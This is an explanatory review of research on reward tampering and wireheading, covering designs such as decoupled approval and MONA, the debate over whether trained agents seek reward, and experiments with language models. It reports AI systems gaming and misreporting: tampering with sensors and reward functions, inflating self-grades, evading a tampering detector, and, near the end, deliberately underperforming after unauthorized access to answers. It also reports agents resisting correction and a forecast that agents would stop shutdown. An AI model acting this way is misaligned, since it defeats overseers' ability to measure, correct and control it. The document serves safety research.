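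*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a way to find out where an agent keeps a memory. The experimenter shows the agent a cue and later changes the part of the environment that might be storing the information, such as the agent's position. An agent that remembers the cue internally returns to its original course, while one that relies on its position continues from the new one.

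Replacing a robot's stored history can redirect its actions. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested two trained robot policies in a simulated task where the robot had to return a block to its original tray. Partway through, they replaced its stored history with one from an episode in which the block had come from a different tray. In all 48 trials for each policy, the robot went for the tray in the false history and failed the task. When they instead rebuilt the robot's own history, 48 of 48 trials succeeded with one policy and 47 of 48 with the other.

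A false memory sometimes has less influence than this. In a block-swapping task, exchanging two histories changed the robot's movements in all 24 comparisons but never changed which tray it chose. On a physical two-armed robot, exchanging histories turned the movement toward the remembered tray in only 3 of 16 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small protected memory could repair the damage. In the simulated block-swapping task, one policy succeeded in 26 of 36 episodes without interference, but in only 6 when the experimenters erased its memory partway through. Restoring a single saved component of 4,096 bytes raised this to 20, as did rebuilding the whole memory. The experimenters chose when to restore it, so the robot did not have to detect the loss.

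## Objectives under which tampering does not pay

Secure memory and authentication codes make tampering harder, but an agent that gains from tampering still has a reason to get around them. Several researchers have looked for objectives under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering, even if it were easy.

### Utility calculated from a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* develops the change that Dai suggested in 2002, which was to give the agent objectives about the environment itself. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of that model. It can't see the state directly, so it averages over the possibilities:

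$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $q$ is the most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states. If the cleaning robot is 80% sure that the kitchen is clean, and a clean kitchen is worth 1, its utility is 0.8. Hanging a photograph in front of the camera doesn't raise this utility, because the robot's history records that it hung the photograph.

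In one of Hibbard's two small examples with a delusion box, the agent can observe a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. An agent that uses the box to overwrite its observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

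The agent avoids the box because it needs accurate information. In a deterministic environment, it no longer has this reason once its model is accurate, because it can then predict everything without looking. Using the box would then neither help nor harm it. Hibbard offers the two examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents behaves this way.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts out as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must match to something in the model. This can go wrong in several ways:

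- The description matches nothing. The agent then fails, or keeps exploring in the hope of finding a match.
- The model contains a false connection. Hibbard notes that random events can coincide with the agent's actions. A robot that happened to beep whenever somebody else cleaned the floor might conclude that beeping cleans floors, and beep instead of cleaning.
- The model does not separate the world from its appearance. In Hibbard's other example, the agent can tell them apart because a hidden sequence continues while the box is on and has usually kept its place when the agent turns the box off. An agent without such experience might take a picture of a clean floor for a clean floor.
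- The model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a reward function that reads these numbers would then encourage the opposite behavior.

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value, so that designers don't have to choose one utility function in advance. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on its observations. But an agent that can alter its observations might do so to raise the probability of whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

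### Reward as evidence about a hidden goal

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to stop an agent from doing this. In their model, a judge with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state $s$ and emits an inner reward $u^*(s)$. The agent knows neither $u^*$ nor the inner reward. It sees only

$$r=d_s(u^*(s))$$

where $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward in state $s$. If the sensor works, $r$ equals the inner reward.

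Treating $r$ as evidence about $u^*$ does not remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose a chess agent can choose between a neutral position and a lost one. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that gives losing a utility of −1, and 1/3 to one that gives losing a utility of 1. Both give the neutral position a utility of 0. If the agent loses and also fixes its reward sensor at 1, the observed reward fits only the second function. The agent expects to become certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and loses on purpose.

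Without any restriction, an agent that uses observed reward as evidence about which utility function is correct makes the same choices as an ordinary reward-seeker. Every utility function that fits the evidence gives the state a utility equal to the observed reward, so the expected utility is just the reward.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways to predict its reward. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will report $r$ in state $s$, including any effects of tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

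$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r$$

If the chess agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a one-third probability that losing has a utility of 1. The rule forbids this action. With a working sensor, losing has an expected utility of $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the agent scores an action only by the states it may lead to, each judged by the average of the candidate utility functions:

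$$\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,\bar u(s),\qquad \bar u(s)=\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent can't gain by changing it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that it is there, but deciding to open the fridge is not.

The rule was also tested in a toy model with five situations, four sensor conditions and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the agent following the rule could choose only states in which the sensor worked.

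The theorem requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor works. Designers could calibrate them using a few states where they know the sensor works, and two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. In that case the rule, taken literally, could forbid honest actions too.

The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The test permits some damage to the sensor. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the rule allows the agent to leave its sensor stuck at 0. The agent has no incentive to do this but might do it by accident. A candidate utility function might also assign high utility to a high sensor reading itself, and an agent that gave this function enough weight would tamper deliberately.

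### Incentives as paths

A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive to tamper comes from. It has nodes for the agent's actions, the rewards it optimizes and other variables. An arrow into a reward or another variable means that the node at its start can directly affect the node at its end. An arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward. Even with such a path, there may be no incentive, because the effect along it could be zero.

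For the cleaning robot, let $A_1$ be its first action, $S_2$ the state of the floor afterward, $\Theta_2$ its reward function at that time and $R_2$ its reward. Two of the paths are

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

A cleaning robot can increase its reward by cleaning or by editing its reward function. Its designers want to remove the incentive to edit the function while keeping the incentive to clean.

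*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses such diagrams to separate two problems. One is reward-function tampering, which changes $\Theta_2$. The agent can do this by editing the code or by feedback tampering, such as replacing the manufacturer's software update with one it designed.

Input tampering changes the information the reward function receives about the world without changing the function itself, for example by hanging a photograph in front of the camera. Its path is $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$, where $O_2$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_2$ determines how the observation depends on the state.

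### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's main example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. At each step the agent's reward is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter can be 1 or −1. They start out reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters. Two other tiles let the agent flip the parameters itself. One rock and one diamond in the goal area are together worth 0 under both the mistaken and the corrected reward function, but 2 if the agent sets both parameters to 1.

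Under current-reward optimization, the agent uses its present reward function to score everything it expects to happen later. At step $k$, it maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. This cuts the direct path from $\Theta_2$ to the reward, but a longer path may remain:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions, like the realistic agent described earlier, has a reason to resist correction. An agent that plans without considering those changes, like the ignorant agent, lacks that reason.

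Two further designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. A direct learner treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward function, which the agent cannot change. A counterfactual learner uses the reward function the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Manipulating the real user would not change that reward function.

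| Agent | What it does in the grid | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-seeker | Sets both parameters to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds | Tampers |
| Current reward, foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Keeps a mistaken goal |
| Current reward, ignores changes | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Does not protect its goal from accidents |
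| Direct learner | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | May go too far to get information, for example by interrogating the user |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case |

The agent that ignores changes is the easiest to correct, but it can waste effort. It may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction and then have to push them out again.

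Both versions of current-reward optimization assume that the reward function scores only the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent may want to change it to show them that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes to its reward function, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

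Direct learning needs a rule for how far to trust each kind of evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designers have to supply it. With a bad rule, the agent might dismiss a valid correction.

None of these designs prevents input tampering by itself. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A standard reward-seeker fills its view with diamonds and walks to the goal area. The paper's solution is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard suggested, and to have the agent ignore the effects of changing either its reward function or its model of the world. This works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has made progress.

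### When observed reward is not enough

These designs need some reliable information about what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent can't be guaranteed to perform well without it. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. For example, a household robot might short-circuit its sensor in the shower and observe a reward of 1, although the true reward is 0.

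If rewards can be corrupted in any way, an agent can't learn anything about the true rewards from the ones it observes. For every world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward $R$ becomes $1-R$, with a corruption function that makes the observations identical. Because the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two worlds therefore add up to $t$, so a policy that earns more in one world earns equally less in the other.

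Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the true world. By the theorem, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret any agent could have. The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking could be the false one.

Limiting the corruption may not be enough. Suppose the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, can reach any state and stay there, and lives in a world where many states have high rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct such cases where the average regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 20 such states, that is 0.95 out of a possible 1. Even an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward has this regret, because it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

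One remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback, the agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote using feedback from more than $2q$ states, so three are enough when one is corrupt. A single source is also enough if the designers know that it is safe. But a majority vote does not help if the person giving the feedback makes the same mistake in every state.

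Another remedy, quantilization, needs no extra information. The agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If a fraction $f$ of the states is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret to at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt f\right)^2$$

The bound on regret is 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, but 0.53 if 10% are. It assumes that good states are common and that the agent can stay in the one it picks. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for agents that have to keep moving, but consider it impractical to compute.

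### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to single actions. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

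Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An agent scored on the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, it receives an average score of $1+5=6$ when it asks about working and $0+5=5$ when it asks about tampering, so working still scores 1 point higher.

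Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one standard type of learning algorithm, corruption of this kind does not change the expected update. Their proof assumes that tampering changes the score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, an assumption they consider too strong for many real settings.

The assumption fails if tampering raises only the score for tampering. In this example, if tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, those answers average 5 while answers about working average 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, answers about tampering average $10p$, so working averages higher as long as $p$ is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when such actions are rare enough, but leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

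They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent observes ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
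| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% measures accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself. The approval agents considered only the current step, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when the blocks lay on their route to the apples.

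Penalizing tampering works only if the designers can detect it. In the experiment, the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The figures average only two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a human supervisor would probably be less accurate.

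### Short horizons and a blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a short horizon to prevent tampering that takes several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training does not credit an action with the rewards that follow it, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

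Their sensor-tampering test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in. Each box earns a reward of 1, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the reward for the second box always exceeds the penalty for the extra steps.

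*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the results from the original project's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never exploited the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

The approval in that comparison was essentially perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find horizons at which the agent solved the task without blocking the camera.

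MONA does not prevent tampering that raises reward within a single step. In Ring and Orseau's delusion box, for example, one action both programs the box and changes the next reward. Decoupled approval is better suited to such cases, unless the tampering action raises only its own score.

Tampering can also return if the overseer's approval depends on an action's actual outcome. In another experiment, a language model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the right loan decision in the data. When approval depended on the score of a fixed model's decision based on the summary, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. It did not learn to do this when approval came from a rater who judged only the summary.

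The drawback of this protection is that the agent may not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. For example, Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. They proposed the method for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and did not recommend it for the systems of that time.

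Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behavior or to hacking, and the approval score was the difference between their estimates. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the experiment does not show whether learned approval is safe.

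### The routes each proposal closes

Some of these methods can be combined. Decoupled approval already uses a short horizon, and an agent that ignores changes to its reward function can also calculate its reward from beliefs. The table lists what each method does on its own.

| Proposal | Tampering it makes unprofitable | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based utility, Hibbard | Faked observations | An accurate model and a description that matches the right part of it | Changes to the model; mistakes in the model |
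| Value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter | Faked reward used as evidence about the goal | Two reward predictions that agree whenever the sensor works | Accidental sensor damage; goals that value the signal itself |
| Current-reward optimization that foresees changes | Rewriting the reward function to get easier rewards | A reward function that is private, scores only the world and carries no information about it | Avoiding correction; faked inputs |
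| Current-reward optimization that ignores changes | Rewriting the reward function or avoiding correction | A reward function that is private and scores only the world | Accidental changes to the goal; faked inputs |
| Direct and counterfactual learning | Manipulating feedback to get an easier goal | A correct rule for weighing evidence, or correct predictions about the hypothetical case | Harmful ways of getting information; faked inputs |
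| Decoupled feedback, Everitt and colleagues | False rewards in a few states | A safe source, or more than $2q$ sources, for each state | Errors that are the same everywhere |
| Quantilization | None; it limits the harm from a few falsely rewarding states | Many states with high true rewards | Widespread corruption |
| Decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues | Raising the scores of all actions equally | Accurate approval | Actions that raise only their own score |
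| MONA, Farquhar and colleagues | Tampering that needs preparation | Approval that does not depend on outcomes | Tampering that pays off in one step |

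## Whether trained agents pursue their own reward signal

Most proposals for removing the incentive to tamper treat the agent as a maximizer of its objective. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces such agents. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced learner would take control of its reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's behavior without becoming its main goal, so wireheading is unlikely unless something specific in training leads to it.

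### Two models that fit every past reward

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the agent's past rewards are explained equally well by a distal model, in which reward is the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera records.

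The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box shows (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model) by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1 while the box shows a lower number, the distal model is false, and the best plan is to control what the camera sees. The designers cannot refute the proximal model by sending more rewards, because every reward they send arrives through the camera.

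The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption by judging each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the distal model. A chess program probably has one, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a model of the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess.
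4. Testing is cheap.
5. If nobody can show that taking control of the reward is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The further ahead an agent plans, the less probable the proximal model has to be for a test to be worthwhile. Suppose the box shows 0.6 on average. By the same calculation as for testing a delusion box, an agent that cares equally about the next 100 steps should try the card once it gives the proximal model a probability above $1/(1+100\times0.4)$, or about 2.4%. If it cares about only five steps, the threshold is 33%.

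Cohen expects such an agent to do more than hold up a card, because people would switch it off. To keep its reward at the maximum, it would have to stop them, and it would benefit from any extra security, even an increase in its chance of success from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. This part of the argument depends on the last two assumptions, which are forecasts about what advanced agents could do rather than results about learning.

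One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting cards in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly different proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless the designers have marked it as invalid. He thought it worth investigating whether repeating the trick might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it.

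### Reward as a cause of behavior

Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which directly adjust a policy to make actions that earned reward more likely. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Computations about the button did not lead to the reward, so training does not strengthen them. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press more and collect less trash. A robot that values collecting trash therefore leaves the button alone, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal.

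Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner considers these proofs irrelevant to advanced agents, because a real agent cannot try every action, and a capable one will avoid experiences that would change its values. He compares this to a person who never becomes addicted to cocaine because they never try it. He concedes that an agent might accidentally press a button that gives it reward early in training and get into the habit. He advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until it can foresee how pressing it would change its values.

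A common objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim.

### Replies from both sides

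In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, should therefore favor policies that choose actions this way over time. He thought incomplete exploration could prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

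Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that getting reward and doing the task often coincide in an agent's early experience, so the agent may come to want either or both. If it wants to do the task first and is capable enough, it can avoid situations that would teach it to want reward instead. He preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent *won't necessarily* try to maximize reward. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this works less well if the reward always differs slightly from the task. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like.

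Cohen replied on the podcast Hear This Idea that some tasks cannot be done without pursuing reward. Suppose an agent gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to find out early what raises the score, and then do that. It must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with any observation that arrives through a physical device. He thinks evolution is a weak counterexample because it is slow and learns only from real lives, while a training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a policy on situations that have not happened yet.

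Whether reward is the target also depends on the type of algorithm. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an argument by the writer gwern that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models raise a further problem for the trash-robot example. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner noted that he had not yet analyzed the effect of this earlier training.

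The two sides agree more about whether an AI would want to control the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that an AI would probably want to control it anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking instead of reward-seeking, though the difference may not matter much to the people who lose control of the button.

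### How to tell a habit from a goal

An agent that tampers may have reward as its goal, or training may simply have reinforced the actions involved. It may also want reward as a means to something else. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Test | Reinforced habit | Goal of reward | Another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that a rewarded action no longer pays | It continues until further training changes it | It stops | It stops if the action was only a means to reward |
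| Offer a way to raise reward that training never reinforced | It has no particular tendency to use it | It uses it | It uses it only if reward helps with the goal |
| Offer reward without the task, or the task without reward | It does whatever most resembles its training | It takes the reward | It takes whichever serves the goal |
| Give the agent control of its reward button | It has no plan for it | It sets reward to the maximum and guards it | It stops updates that would change its goal |

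High reward during training does not distinguish the three columns, because all three kinds of agent can earn it.

### Early experiments

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir modeled wireheading as drug addiction. They trained Q-learning agents to play Snake on an 8-by-8 grid. A healthy seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. A "drug" gave $k$ times that reward but made the snake $u$ cells longer, which made survival harder. They compared a worthless drug with two rewarding ones ($k=1.5$, $u=4$ and $k=6$, $u=8$). They repeated each training run 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations, and each test 100 times.

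Agents trained with a rewarding drug scored lower than the others. They ate slightly more drugs than healthy seeds, but the difference was not significant. The paper also derives a condition that guarantees addiction:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma}>n^2-L_0$$

Here $n$ is the width of the grid and $L_0$ is the snake's initial length. Behzadan and colleagues state that their third setting meets this condition, but with $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_0=4$ the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 60. $k$ would have to exceed 55 to meet it.

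The drug is an ordinary object in the game and gives the reward the designers specified, so eating it is not tampering. The agents also received less total reward than they could have, as did Metoyer's agents with a reset button. The experiment shows that a large immediate reward can hinder learning, but it gives no evidence that the agents had reward as a goal.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then gave them a chance to modify their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is the second test in the table, because training had not reinforced that particular edit. The low rate counts against a strong general drive for reward, even after a curriculum designed to encourage gaming. But the few edits show that gaming can spread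 from one kind of task to another.

### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting (November 2025), gives models direct control of their reward. It begins with a lemma about when tampering is optimal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A tampering action $a_w$ is available in every state and always gives an expected reward of 1, while any honest action $a$ gives at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$. The lemma states that tampering is then strictly better in every state $s$ and at every discount factor:

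$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\ \geq\ 1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

The proof compares the two actions. An agent that always tampers receives 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most any agent can get. An agent that takes one honest action first receives at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for it, and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step on. Its total is therefore at most

$$r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

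Since $1/(1-\gamma)-\gamma/(1-\gamma)=1$, the difference is at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$. Unlike the cleaning robot's break-in, tampering here pays immediately, so discounting makes no difference.

In the experiment, a model writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1. If the grade is the reward, a grade of 1 always earns the maximum. The lemma therefore predicts that the best policy inflates its grades, but not that its answers are bad, because a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward when both are graded 1.

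Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

- In Control, the model did not grade itself, and its reward was an external score for the answer.
- In Honest, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was its reward.

The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text.

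Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, a difference of about 0.37. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. The two conditions used the same prompts, so control over the reward explains the difference between them.

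Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but the scoring method may also contribute, since a good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score. Some of the extra inflation in Selfgrade may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades, since Llama's summaries scored only about 0.05 there, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Mistral, however, still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

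This is wireheading, but a learned habit is enough to explain it. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an output more likely if it earned more than the recent average. Suppose a model usually gives itself 0.6 and occasionally 1. Each grade of 1 beats the average by about 0.4, so training makes that grade more likely, even if the model doesn't represent any connection between grades and reward. The models had the equivalent of Turner's button available in every round, a situation he advises designers to avoid.

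A follow-up could tell trained models that the reward was now 1 minus the grade, and check their grades before any further training. A model whose goal is reward should switch to giving itself low grades, while one that gives itself high grades out of habit should continue to do so. The two models were small, and larger ones might respond differently to the training and the test.

### Habits in text gridworlds

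In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text for language models to play. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the grid in text characters and listed the actions, but did not mention the goal or the reward.

In one environment, the agent has to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both were 5.01. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with tampering with observations, but it may not have been deliberate, because nobody had told the models what they were supposed to do. Good scores can also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on accepting interruptions because it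 mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. All four models did well in the whisky environment.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the environments. One was a boat race in which the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models' observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score, which measures progress around the track, ended near 0. The untrained versions showed no such gap, so training produced it.

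Completing laps of the track would have given about as much reward as the loop. Without training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and collected an observed reward of 24.07. An agent that wanted reward would therefore have had no particular reason to prefer the loop. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to exploration, saying that the models found the loop immediately and that training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap. In another environment, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed convergence on a shortcut but did not prevent it.

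The designers of that environment want the agent never to use a certain shortcut, but using it lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25, so it seems to have used the shortcut mainly when nobody was supervising. This looks like reward-seeking, but training rewarded this distinction, so the model could have learned two separate habits, one for when a supervisor is present and one for when none is.

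### Models that reason about their graders

Many recent models think in text before they act, and some of this text is about how somebody will score them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe several cases from 2026:

- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a secret set of tests.
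- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
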